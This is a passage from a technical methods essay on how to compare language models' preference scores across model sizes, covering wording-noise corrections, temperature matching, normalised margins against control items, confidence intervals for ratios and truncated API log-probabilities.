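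1. For each item, calculate the variance of its margins across wordings, dividing by $K-1$. The average over items estimates the wording variance $\sigma_w^2$.
2. Average each item's margins over its wordings, and calculate the variance of these averages across items.
3. Subtract $\sigma_w^2/K$ from that variance, since averaging $K$ wordings leaves this much noise. The remainder estimates how much the items' underlying margins vary.

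Take a small and a large model that both have a mean margin of 0.4 and are tested with three wordings:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Wording variance | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Variance of the item averages | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Variance after correction | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Win share on one wording | 66% | 74% |
| Win share on the averages | 71% | 77% |
| Win share after correction | 79% | 79% |

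The large model has a higher win share, but only because of wording noise. Averaging the three wordings removes some of this noise, and the correction removes the rest. The corrected win share, $\Phi(0.4/\sqrt{0.25})$, assumes that the underlying margins are normally distributed, though the result depends less on this assumption with more wordings. Both models should have the same number of wordings, because in this example averaging more of them raises a model's win share even though the model is unchanged.

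In Potash's results, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average inconsistency, 0.26 in log-odds, but after the correction for wording, Gemini's persistent inconsistency was 0.28 and GLM's was 0.11. The 95% interval for GLM included zero. Potash calculated the intervals with 2,000 bootstrap samples of 83 test cases, some of which came from the same item. The intervals were wide because there were so few cases.

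Paraphrases do not capture every kind of noise. If all the wordings share a phrase that favours one answer, its effect stays in the average. Variation that remains after correction may reflect real differences between items or other artefacts of the test. Inconsistent choices can also have a structure. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that random noise around a single ranking could not explain models' inconsistent pairwise choices for any combination of model and dataset tested. An average ranking for such a model may combine several distinct orderings and match none of them.

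### Word order and newspaper style

In *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) trained models of three sizes on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They first rewrote noun phrases with more than one kind of modifier so that each kept only one, so the models could learn from "two dogs" and "fluffy dogs" but not from "two fluffy dogs". The researchers compared the log-probabilities of normal and swapped orders in 150 pairs of sentences, using five separately trained models of each size.

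| Parameters | Mean margin | Win share | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 million | 1.12 | 76.0% | 86.95 |
| 110 million | 1.11 | 73.3% | 87.56 |
| 350 million | 0.87 | 70.0% | 88.46 |

All three sizes preferred the normal order, and neither score differed significantly between sizes overall. Most of the apparent decline came from phrases such as "these two dogs", where the win share fell from 94% in the smallest model to 80% in the largest. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld describe the effect of size as very small, with a coefficient of −0.002. If size is in millions of parameters, as the fitted values suggest, the margin drops by about 0.6 from the smallest model to the largest, which is more than a quarter of the smallest model's margin on these phrases.

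Perplexity, the exponential of the log loss, did not improve with size either. It was slightly worse in the larger models, perhaps because 100 million tokens were too few for them to benefit from their extra parameters. So the study can't show what happens to preferences when larger models predict text better, though it is a useful example of reporting both scores.

In an older study, the win share did rise with model size. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented biographies of 1,000 people and gave each person two conflicting sets of facts, such as different birthplaces. One set was written like a newspaper and the other like social media posts. They trained models further on both versions, then compared the probabilities of two short, plainly worded statements, one for each version. The win share was the percentage of comparisons in which the statement matching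 the newspaper version had the higher probability. In Pythia models it grew with size and was 77.3% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

A common scale factor is unlikely to explain the growth in the score, though the proof doesn't strictly apply to statements of several tokens. The score measures which facts a model retained after fine-tuning, however, not how much the original base model favoured newspaper style. Noise could also plausibly explain the growth. A small model that learned neither version well would score near 50%, while a larger one that retained more could score higher with the same underlying lean towards newspapers. The lean also varied by type of fact. In Llama 2 7B, the newspaper version won 77.6% of comparisons about birth dates but only 52.5% of those about employers.

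## Temperature matching

Rank-based measures ignore how strong a preference is. To keep that information, a researcher can divide the larger model's logits by a temperature $T$, chosen so that the model is as sharp as the smaller one on a separate set of items, and then compare the two models' preferences. This needs no new runs if the researcher has saved the logits. Saved probabilities work equally well, because dividing their logarithms by $T$ and renormalising gives the same result as dividing the logits, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*.

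### The procedure

1. Choose reference items that have nothing to do with the preference under test.
2. Calculate the entropy of each model's answer distribution on every reference item at $T = 1$, and average over the items.
3. Find the temperature at which the larger model's average entropy equals the smaller model's.
4. Divide the larger model's logits on the preference items by that temperature.
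5. Recalculate the preference score and compare the two models.

Step 3 requires only a simple search because average entropy rises with temperature. The researcher raises the temperature if the larger model's entropy is too low and lowers it if the entropy is too high.

Suppose the three models in the five-item example also answer four control questions. Large model A's margins on these questions are twice the small model's, and large model B's equal the small model's.

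| | Small model | Large model A | Large model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins on control items | 1.5, −1.0, 0.5, −0.3 | 3.0, −2.0, 1.0, −0.6 | 1.5, −1.0, 0.5, −0.3 |
| Average entropy on control items | 0.87 bits | 0.65 bits | 0.87 bits |
| Matching temperature | | 2 | 1 |
| Average probability before matching | 59.5% | 66.8% | 68.4% |
| Average probability after matching | 59.5% | 59.5% | 68.4% |

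After matching, A's score equals the small model's, while B's is still 8.9 points higher, because B's margins rose only on the preference items.

Small errors in the temperature have little effect on the score in this example. Model A would score 60.4% at $T = 1.8$ and 58.7% at $T = 2.2$. With few control items the temperature error could be larger, so a bootstrap should resample the control items too and refit the temperature each time.

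Like decisiveness, entropy has to be calculated for each item and then averaged. Mattei and Loureiro point out that a higher temperature spreads out each item's distribution but doesn't necessarily spread out the average of those distributions.

Two properties make temperature a natural tool for matching. Among all distributions with a chosen entropy, the rescaled one is the closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Temperature is also the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes a model's top answer. Matching therefore alters the larger model as little as possible. The researcher still has to assume that the two models' preferences on the control items are equally strong, much as the Swait–Louviere test needs shared weights before it can measure scale.

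### Which sharpness to match

Ordinary text is the easiest reference material to collect. A researcher can run both models on Wikipedia articles, for example, and match the average entropy of their next-token predictions. But larger models have lower entropy on such text partly because they predict it better, and matching would treat that knowledge as excess sharpness.

Suppose that on two-choice factual questions, a small model gives its favoured answer a probability of 70% and is right 70% of the time, while a large model gives 90% and is right 90% of the time. To match the small model's entropy, the large one needs a temperature of 2.6. If the large model also gives 69% to one side of an unrelated political question, that temperature lowers the figure to 58%. This error arises only because the large model is more accurate on the factual questions.

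Another option is to choose the temperature at which a model's confidence matches its accuracy on questions with known answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) popularized this method in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They found the temperature that gave a trained classifier the lowest log loss on labelled examples held out from training, then used that temperature on new examples. To measure the result, they sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. For a 110-layer image classifier, a single temperature reduced this average gap, called the expected calibration error, from 16.5% to 1.3%.

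Mattei and Loureiro trace the use of temperature for calibration to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same parameter to test whether probability forecasts varied too much or too little, though Guo and colleagues knew of no use before their own. If a model gets every labelled question right, its log loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, so the questions must be hard enough for it to make mistakes. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) proposes a similar method, which sets the average confidence equal to the accuracy.

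Rescaling models before comparing them has a precedent. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) compares families of networks both with and without temperature scaling, because differences in confidence can hide other trends between them.

Calibrating a model removes only the confidence that its accuracy doesn't support, so two calibrated models can still differ in sharpness. In the example above, both models are already calibrated, so both keep a temperature of 1 and the large model's political answer stays at 69%. Mattei and Loureiro report that language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, which suggests that the correction would be small for many base models.

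However, a temperature calibrated on factual questions may not carry over to opinion questions. Guo and colleagues assume that the labelled examples and the new ones come from the same distribution, but questions about chemistry and questions about taxes don't. Opinion questions about taxes also have no right answers, so the researcher can't check whether the temperature is calibrated for them.

Control choices avoid both difficulties if they have the same format as the preference items and no right answers, but letter bias can still distort the matching. In the earlier example, two models both favour an answer by 0.4, and the letter bias is 4 in the small model and 1 in the large one. If neither model has any preference on the control items and the researcher calculates entropy from prompts in a single order, the small model looks four times as sharp, and matching sets the large model's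 temperature to 0.25. That raises the large model's margin on the preference item to 1.6 and its score from 60% to 83%. The researcher can prevent this by averaging each item's margins over the two answer orders and calculating entropy from the average.

The choice of target can change the conclusion. If model A's temperature were 1.3 when matched on neutral text, 2 on control choices and 1 on calibration, its preference score would be 63.8%, 59.5% or 66.8%, respectively. Control choices are the best of the three targets for testing whether a preference grew more than the model's preferences in general. Calibration is a useful check when the larger model may be overconfident.

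### Keeping the reference items separate

It may seem simpler to match entropy on the preference items themselves, since those are the items that matter. But entropy falls whenever margins move away from zero, whether the cause is a scale factor or a stronger preference. For small margins, the drop below the maximum is roughly proportional to the square of the margin:

$$H \approx 1 - \frac{m^2}{8 \ln 2} \text{ bits}$$

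Model B's shift of 0.4 raises the average squared margin on the five items from 0.32 to 0.80. Its average entropy is 0.88 bits, compared with 0.95 for the small model. Matching the small model's entropy on these items requires a temperature of about 1.6 for Model B, which lowers its score from 68.4% to 62.1%. Only 2.6 points of the original 8.9-point difference remain, even though Model B was never sharper than the small model.

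Adjusting temperature to match two models' entropy on a single two-way question makes their preferences equally strong, because entropy determines the size of the margin between the two answers. The models can then differ only in which answer they favour.

Reference items that are only related to the preference cause a milder version of the same error. If a larger model has shifted towards one party on both taxes and public spending, using the spending questions as controls would remove part of the shift on taxes.

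### When one temperature is not enough

A single temperature works only if the larger model is sharper by the same factor on every kind of item. Suppose its margins are three times the smaller model's on factual questions but the same on opinion questions. Matching on the factual questions gives a temperature of 3, which lowers the probability of the preferred answer from 60% to 53% on an opinion question with a margin of 0.4. Matching on a mix of both gives a temperature between 1 and 3, which is too low for the factual questions and too high for the opinion questions.

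Guo and colleagues found some evidence that a single temperature can be enough. They also fitted a separate multiplier for each class, and the multipliers came out nearly equal. But each test used a single dataset, mostly of images. Base models answering multiple-choice questions with lettered options are a harder case, because their bias toward particular letters weakens as the models get larger.

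Mattei and Loureiro list methods in which a second neural network chooses a temperature for each input. This flexibility helps with calibration, where the right answers constrain the network's choices. A comparison of preferences has no such constraint, so a temperature that varies between items could cancel a real change in preference along with the sharpening.

A more cautious approach is to divide the control items into a few kinds in advance, such as facts, tastes and everyday choices, and find a temperature for each kind. If the temperatures are close, a common scale factor is a reasonable description. If they vary widely, say from 1 to 3, the researcher should report the preference score at both ends of the range.

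### Answers of several tokens

There are two ways to apply a temperature to longer answers, and they can give opposite results. The usual way is to divide the logits by $T$ at every token and multiply the resulting probabilities. Take two answers that begin with different tokens, each with a probability of 0.5. The first answer's next token has a probability of 0.40, and ten alternatives have 0.06 each. The second answer's next token has a probability of 0.45, and the only alternative has 0.55.

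| Temperature | First answer | Second answer | Second answer's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.225 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 70% |

The second answer leads at $T = 1$ and trails at $T = 0.5$. Lowering the temperature raises the probability of the 0.40 token because it is much more probable than any of its scattered alternatives. The 0.45 token becomes less probable because one alternative is more probable than it is. Raising the temperature to 2 widens the second answer's lead from 53% to 70%, so an adjustment meant to weaken the larger model's preference makes it look stronger.

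*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) contains a short proof of where the difference arises. With a scale factor $\beta = 1/T$, token-by-token rescaling gives an answer $x$ the probability

$$r(x) = \frac{p(x)^{\beta}}{\prod_t Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_v p(v \mid x_{<t})^{\beta}$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ that could come next. The divisor depends on the rivals at each step, so it differs between answers. At $\beta = 2$, the second step's divisor is 0.196 for the first answer and 0.505 for the second. As *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) puts it, low-temperature sampling favours tokens with many unlikely continuations, whereas sharpening the whole sequence favours tokens with a few very likely ones.

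Rescaling whole sequences raises the probability of each complete answer to the power $\beta$ and divides the results by a common constant, so the answers keep their order of probability. At $T = 0.5$, the second answer would still lead, with 56% of the two answers' combined probability. But the constant is a sum over every possible text, which Cao and colleagues call intractable. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ texts of just ten tokens. *Power-SMC* (2026) approximates the rescaled distribution by drawing samples and weighting them.

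A researcher who compares only two fixed answers doesn't need the divisor, because it cancels when one probability is divided by the other. The rescaled odds are $(p_A/p_B)^{\beta}$. The researcher still can't compute each answer's rescaled probability among all possible texts, because that requires the divisor.

The right method depends on how the larger model became sharper. If training doubled all of its logits, halving them at each token restores the original probabilities exactly, even where the order of the answers has changed. Rescaling whole answers cannot undo such a reversal, but it is correct if the model's margins between complete answers have all doubled instead. Researchers can't tell from the preference scores which of these happened, so they should report results from both methods when the answers are long.

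Entropy matching can also fail on long answers, because more than one temperature may give the required entropy. Mattei and Loureiro give a two-token example that starts with a choice between two almost equally likely tokens. The slightly less likely one leads to a nearly certain second token, and the slightly more likely one leads to another choice between two almost equally likely tokens. As the scale factor rises from 2 to 10, the second route becomes more likely, and the entropy of the whole text rises from 1.52 to 1.55 bits.

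*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) shows that the two kinds of temperature have the same effect on the last token of a text, since nothing follows it. They are therefore equivalent for one-token answers, such as "yes" and "no".

### A test on human reading times

Researchers studying how people read have tried adjusting the temperature of base models of different sizes. People take longer to read words that are hard to predict, and psycholinguists measure this difficulty with surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability. Larger language models predict text better than smaller ones, but their surprisal often predicts human reading times less accurately. One possible reason is that larger models are more confident than readers because they were trained on far more text than people read.

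In *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times*, Liu, Škrjanec and Demberg (2024) tested how well surprisal from four GPT-2 models predicts English reading times at temperatures from 1 to 10. They used three corpora. The Dundee corpus records eye movements, while in the Natural Stories and Brown corpora readers pressed a key to see each new word. They first predicted reading times from features such as word length and frequency, then added surprisal for each model and temperature and measured how much the log-likelihood of the data improved.

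At a temperature of 1, GPT-2 small fitted the reading times best, and the fit worsened with model size. A higher temperature improved the fit in all twelve combinations of model and corpus. The table gives the best temperature for each and, in brackets, how much more surprisal improved the fit at that temperature than at 1.

| Model | Parameters | Dundee | Natural Stories | Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
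| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 2.75 (22.5%) | 2.5 (60.3%) | 2.5 (13.7%) |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 3.0 (42.0%) | 2.5 (63.0%) | 2.5 (16.2%) |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 3.0 (39.9%) | 2.5 (82.6%) | 2.75 (21.8%) |
| GPT-2 xl | 1.5 billion | 3.25 (43.2%) | 2.5 (89.0%) | 2.75 (24.4%) |

The larger models generally gained more, which narrowed the gap between sizes, but the smaller models still fitted better at their best temperatures. This is strong evidence against pure sharpening. If GPT-2 xl were a sharper copy of GPT-2 small, its best temperature would be higher by the factor separating their logits, and the two would fit equally well at their best temperatures. But the best temperature was the same for all four models on Natural Stories and only 18% higher for xl than for small on Dundee. Liu and colleagues tried temperatures in steps of 0.25 over most of this range, so they could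 have missed small differences.

Overconfidence in the usual sense cannot explain larger models' poor fit to reading times either, because calibration tended to improve with size. The temperature that suited human readers made calibration far worse, raising the expected calibration error of GPT-2 small on Dundee from 1.4% to 28.7%. Tuning the temperature for calibration would have barely changed the model's output distribution, whereas fitting reading times required flattening it heavily.

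Liu and colleagues then found that most of the benefit came from words that GPT-2 splits into several tokens. Names of people and places, which GPT-2 often splits, benefited especially. This may be because temperature is applied to each token separately. Suppose a word has a probability of 1%. If it is a single token and the other candidates are one token at 50% and 49 tokens at 1% each, a temperature of 2 raises the word's probability to 1.8%. If it is two tokens at 10% each, and each competes with 90 tokens at 1% each, the same temperature lowers the word's probability to about 0.1%. Raising the temperature can therefore penalize split words, which tend to be long and rare and which people read slowly anyway.

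They offer three explanations. Readers may underestimate the probability of rare words, in which case a higher temperature corrects a real difference between people and models. The gain may instead be an artefact of splitting words into tokens. Or readers may look several times at the long words that the model splits, which lengthens their reading times for reasons unrelated to surprisal. To test the second explanation, they suggest retraining GPT-2 with a vocabulary that includes every word in the reading data as a single token.

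A follow-up by Chetani, Škrjanec and Demberg, *Analyzing the Effects of Temperature-Scaled Surprisal for Subword Reading Times*, gives partial evidence that the effect is real. They again used GPT-2 small and divided the Dundee eye movements among the tokens within each word. A higher temperature improved the fit for single-token words and for the first token of split words, so the gain does not come only from adding up several tokens. It did not help with middle or final tokens, perhaps because these are easy to guess once the reader has seen the word's start. The study shares two authors with the original, so it isn't an independent replication, but it does show that a temperature that suits one token may not suit another in the same word.

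Other researchers explain the effect of size without a scale factor. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) summarises evidence that larger models predict rare words too well, underestimate reading times for names, and overestimate them for function words such as "the". Removing the reading texts from the training data does not eliminate the size effect.

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* that earlier studies looked in the wrong part of the model, which processes text through a series of layers and normally makes its prediction after the last one. They took predictions from the earlier layers of 21 models with up to 66 billion parameters, and found that some inner layers of larger models fitted reading times at least as well as smaller models did. On the self-paced reading times in Natural Stories,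 surprisal from layers between one-fifth and two-fifths of the way through improved the fit by 23.8 on average, compared with 7.1 for layers in the last fifth. Later layers did better on a slower task in which people chose between two possible next words. However, larger models have more layers, so picking the best layer gives them more chances to do well.

*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) relates how well a model's surprisal fits reading times to how closely it resembles the surprisal of an n-gram model, which predicts each word from only the few words before it. On this account, larger models fit worse because they use more of the context. Raising the temperature can make their predictions less extreme, but it doesn't change the ranking of possible next tokens, so it cannot reproduce the predictions of a model that uses less context.

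## Normalised margins and control items

Temperature matching adjusts one model until it is as sharp as another. A researcher can instead divide each model's preference margin by the typical size of its margins on other questions. If a larger model is sharper in a way that increases all its margins by the same factor, this ratio stays the same.

### Dividing by the size of the control margins

Let $m_i$ be a model's margin on preference item $i$, and let $c_1, \dots, c_K$ be the same model's margins on $K$ control items, which have nothing to do with the preference. The normalised margin is

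$$\tilde m_i = \frac{m_i}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k c_k^2}$$

A scale factor $\beta$ multiplies the control margins as well as $m_i$, so it cancels:

$$\frac{\beta m_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\beta c_k)^2}} = \frac{\beta m_i}{\beta s} = \tilde m_i$$

In the five-item example, let the control spread $s$ be 1 in the small model, 2 in large model A and 1 in large model B.

| | Small model | Large model A | Large model B |
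|---|---|---|---|
| Mean margin | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Control spread | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean normalised margin | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The raw mean margin is the same in A and B. After normalisation, A matches the small model and B still shows a doubling.

For single-token answers, normalisation is nearly the same adjustment as temperature matching. Dividing A's logits by 2, the ratio of the two control spreads, would give the same comparison. But normalisation doesn't require searching for a temperature, and it puts any number of models on one scale without choosing one as the reference. Normalised margins are harder to interpret, because a value of 0.4 doesn't correspond to any particular probability.

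Dividing by any measure of typical size that doubles when the margins double will cancel a scale factor. The standard deviation meets this condition, but it changes if the researcher makes the arbitrary choice of which answer to a control item counts as positive differently. The median of the absolute margins also meets the condition, doesn't depend on that choice, and is hardly affected by one item with an extreme margin.

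Separating preference from scale requires an assumption. Normalisation, like temperature matching, assumes that the models' preferences on the control items are equally strong.

### One reference contrast

Economists often divide by a single weight instead of a spread. If a traveller's weights are −0.1 per minute and −0.2 per dollar, the ratio is 0.5, so saving a minute is worth 50 cents. This amount, the traveller's willingness to pay, stays the same if both weights double.

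Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, shows that any factor that multiplies all the weights equally cancels from every such ratio. The divisor is usually the weight on cost, but it can be the weight on any feature, such as travel time. He also shows how the ratio can mislead. If richer people mind a given cost less but mind delays just as much, their willingness to pay for every improvement is higher, even though their weights for the improvements are the same. Similarly, if a larger language model has a weaker preference on the reference contrast, all its other preferences will appear stronger.

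Buchanan and Foster applied the ratio method to the logits of seven open-weight assistants. They showed each assistant 680 pairs of investments, in both orders, and fitted the margin between the two answers as

$$m = \beta\,(\Delta\mu - \lambda\,\Delta R)$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference in expected return, in percentage points, and $\Delta R$ is the difference in risk, measured as the squared standard deviation plus the squared return. The fit gives a weight of $\beta$ for return and $-\beta\lambda$ for risk. Dividing the risk weight by the return weight and changing the sign cancels the scale factor and gives the risk aversion $\lambda$. They estimated the same quantities for five proprietary assistants from sampled choices.

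Across all twelve assistants, the weight for return varied 38-fold and risk aversion less than fourfold. Two pairs differ mainly in size:

| Assistant | Weight for return | Risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.311 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.632 | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 0.005 |

In Qwen3, the weight doubled and the ratio barely moved, which is what sharpening would produce. In Llama 3.1, the weight for return rose fourfold while risk aversion fell by almost half, so the larger model also trades risk against return differently. Two pairs of assistant models can't establish a trend for base models, but they show that a ratio can separate two cases that look alike in the raw margins.

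*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) similarly calculates an assistant's willingness to pay from its choices. It fits one set of weights to each model setting, because there is no population of individuals whose tastes could differ.

### Subtracting a baseline

Another common correction, used in *Surface Form Competition* (2021), divides the probability of an answer after the full prompt by its probability after a short neutral prompt that omits the question, usually just the full prompt's ending. This corrects for answers that are probable in almost any context. In terms of margins, it subtracts the neutral prompt's margin $m_0$ from the full prompt's margin $m$.

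Subtraction removes an offset, but it leaves the scale factor in place:

$$\beta m - \beta m_0 = \beta\,(m - m_0)$$

If a model's margin is 1.0 with the question and 0.6 without it, the difference is 0.4. Doubling all the logits raises it to 0.8. To remove both an offset and a scale factor, the researcher has to subtract first and then divide by the control spread.

The baseline can also explain an apparent shift in preference. Large model B's margin is 0.4 higher than the small model's on every item. If the option of interest is always "No", and B's margin for "No" after the neutral prompt is also 0.4 higher, B has come to favour the word rather than the position it stands for. This is worth checking because *RBCorr* found a moderate bias towards "No" in every model it tested on yes-no questions.

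An offset also inflates the control spread, so letter bias distorts normalisation much as it distorts temperature matching. For example, two models might have control margins that average zero and have a spread of 1 based on content alone, while bias towards the letter A adds 4 to the small model's margins and 1 to the large model's. If every control item appears in one order only, the measured spreads are 4.1 and 1.4. A preference margin of 0.4 in both models then becomes 0.10 in the small model and 0.28 in the large one, making the preference appear nearly three times as strong in the large model. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that position bias becomes much less severe in larger models, so this error is likely to exaggerate their preferences relative to those of smaller models. Averaging each item's margins over both answer orders, as Buchanan and Foster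 did, prevents the error in normalisation too.

Normalisation can also change how much the bias appears to grow with model size. When both options were the same investment, Llama 3.1's scores on Buchanan and Foster's reflexivity index imply a gap between the labels of about 0.33 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.86 in the 70-billion-parameter one, assuming the gap is the same for every pair. Dividing each gap by that model's weight for return gives about 8.5 and 11.5 percentage points of return. The bias therefore appears to grow more than fivefold before normalisation, but only by about a third after it. These figures may not apply to ordinary choices, because the bias arose mainly between nearly identical options.

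### Choosing the controls

Normalising the margins is simple arithmetic, but it is much harder to find control items on which a larger model's preferences differ from a smaller model's only in scale.

Factual questions are the easiest controls to find but probably the worst, because greater knowledge can be mistaken for sharpness, as in temperature matching. If large model A's control spread on factual questions is 3 instead of 2, its mean normalised margin is 0.27, compared with 0.4 in the small model. An unchanged preference then seems to have shrunk by a third.

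Measurements from real base models show how large this error could be. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how far the right answer leads a wrong one in Cerebras-GPT, a family of base models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. When the wrong answer was plausible, such as Paris for the capital of Germany, the average lead rose from 1.62 in the smallest model to 4.93 in the largest. When it was a random word, such as "Telescope", the lead rose from 6.27 to 10.42. A constant preference would appear to fall by two-thirds if divided by the first lead, but by 40% if divided by the second. So even among factual controls, the result depends on which wrong answers the researcher picks.

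Grammatical choices involve knowledge too, but models acquire much of it at smaller sizes. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) tested base models on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". They generated 67,000 pairs at each of three levels of word frequency and counted how often the model gave the correct sentence the higher probability. With common words, Llama 3.1 scored 75.7% at 8 billion parameters and 75.9% at 70 billion, while Qwen2.5 scored 78.1% at 7 billion and 77.3% at 72 billion. Replacing common words with very rare ones lowered the scores by less than 3 points and changed the average margin by no more than 0.24, so vocabulary matters little overall. Scores fell less on pairs that test agreement, like the example, than on pairs that depend on how a particular verb behaves.

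Flat accuracy makes grammar a reasonable control between about 7 and 70 billion parameters. It doesn't prove that the margins would be constant without sharpening, since a model can become more certain of sentences it already gets right. Accuracy changes across a wider range of sizes. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review, finds that larger models and models trained on more text tend to score higher on such tests, and *QFrBLiMP* (2025) finds that accuracy on French sentence pairs rises with the logarithm of model size.

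Another difficulty is that a sentence's log-probability is a sum over many tokens, while most preference margins come from a single token. White and Arase also asked models whether each sentence was acceptable and measured the probability of "Yes", which matches the format of many preference questions. But the smaller Gemma 4 base model was right on only 56.4% of pairs with common words and 49.4% with very rare ones, close to guessing. When a model can't do the task, its margins mostly reflect bias and noise.

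Arbitrary choices, such as picking a number or a hiding place, seem not to depend on knowledge. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked the Llama 3.1 base models for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers from each. The 70-billion-parameter model's answers were less evenly spread than the 8-billion-parameter model's, and both models chose 7 most often. The pattern reversed in a game of hide and seek, where the opponent always searched the place the model was most likely to choose. The opponent found the 8B model 33.1% of the time and the 70B model 24.5% of the time, so the larger model's most likely hiding place had a lower probability on average.

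So these two arbitrary tasks would give scale corrections in opposite directions. Both involve something a model can learn. People asked for a random number tend to say 7, and a better model of human text may reproduce that bias. A better model may also treat the prompt as a request for an even spread and distribute its answers more evenly. If the spread is close to even, the control margins approach zero and can't be used as a divisor.

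If the prompt establishes that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the correct margin is 0.85 for every model, so a researcher can compare each model's margin with that value. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), model size had no clear effect on how much Pythia models' predictions of biased coin flips improved with examples of past outcomes. On a related task with dice, however, base models did worse when the bias was stronger, so a model that misses the correct margin may have misread the evidence.

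| Controls | What can change with size besides scale | Likely effect on a constant preference |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Knowledge of the answers | Appears to shrink |
| Grammatical pairs | Knowledge of grammar, mainly in smaller models | Appears to shrink, but less |
| Arbitrary choices | Human habits, and understanding of the request | Could appear to grow or shrink |

No set of controls is perfect, but grammatical agreement is the best of the three for comparing models above a few billion parameters, provided that its format resembles that of the preference items. Finding that the preference grows under all three sets is much stronger evidence than finding it under a single set chosen after seeing the results.

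### Small denominators and uncertain ratios

A ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero. Hess notes that a group of travellers who nearly ignore cost will have very large, poorly estimated values for everything else. A normalised margin has the same problem when the model assigns nearly equal probabilities to the two answers in the reference contrast.

The usual confidence interval comes from the delta method, which treats the ratio as approximately linear in its two parts. If the numerator $m$ and the denominator $s$ have independent errors, the standard error of their ratio is about

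$$\frac{1}{|s|}\sqrt{\mathrm{se}_m^2 + \left(\frac{m}{s}\right)^2 \mathrm{se}_s^2}$$

*On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) shows in simulations that such intervals can contain the true value too rarely when the denominator is near zero, even in fairly large samples. Fieller's method is safer. It keeps every value $\rho$ for which $m - \rho s$ is statistically compatible with zero:

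$$(m - \rho s)^2 \le 1.96^2\,(\mathrm{se}_m^2 + \rho^2\,\mathrm{se}_s^2)$$

Two cases with the same margin of 0.4 and a standard error of 0.1 show the difference.

| Denominator | Ratio | Delta-method 95% interval | Fieller 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 ± 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.19 to 0.61 | 0.20 to 0.63 |
| 0.2 ± 0.15 | 2.0 | −1.1 to 5.1 | Above 0.64 or below −4.1 |

In the second row, the denominator could well be zero or negative, so the ratio could be arbitrarily large in either direction. *Ratios* (2007) explains that Fieller's limits become unbounded whenever the denominator isn't significantly different from zero. An unbounded interval means the researcher needs a better reference contrast. The delta method hides this problem because it gives a finite interval in the same case.

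A spread over many control items is less fragile than one contrast because it can't be negative and rarely comes close to zero, but noise inflates it. Suppose two models both have a true control spread of 1, but the wording variance is 0.75 in the small model and 0.15 in the large one. With one wording per item, the measured spreads are 1.32 and 1.07, so a raw margin of 0.4 in both models becomes a normalised margin of 0.30 in the small model and 0.37 in the large one. Subtracting the wording variance from the measured variance before taking the square root corrects this. As with temperature matching, the final interval can come from a bootstrap that resamples both the preference items and the control items. In the 2019 simulations, simple bootstrap intervals of this kind became accurate at smaller sample sizes than delta-method intervals.

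### When only the top probabilities are visible

Researchers can read every logit of a model they run themselves, but many companies that host models return log-probabilities for only the most probable tokens, or none at all. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested the 813 model endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers. Of the 710 that responded, 164 returned log-probabilities, usually for the top 20 tokens but sometimes for only 5 or 8.

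If both answers are on the list, their margin is exact because it depends only on their two probabilities. If one is missing, its probability can't exceed that of the least probable token returned, or the total probability left over. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) gives a missing answer the smaller of these two limits, which makes the margin the smallest possible. When several answers are missing, *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) divides the leftover probability equally among them, but warns that this share doesn't bound any one answer's true probability.

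These gaps matter little for probabilities. According to *HALT* (2026), the top 20 tokens hold between 95% and 99.7% of the probability across 12 models. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) filled in missing ratings from OpenAI's models once with the smallest returned probability and once with practically zero, and its overall scores changed by less than 0.004.

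Margins are much more sensitive to missing answers than average probabilities are. A missing answer's probability could be one in ten thousand or one in a million, and either would be negligible in an average probability, but the log-odds differ by 4.6. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), even a list of 200 tokens contained every answer letter for only 78.6% of questions in MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question.

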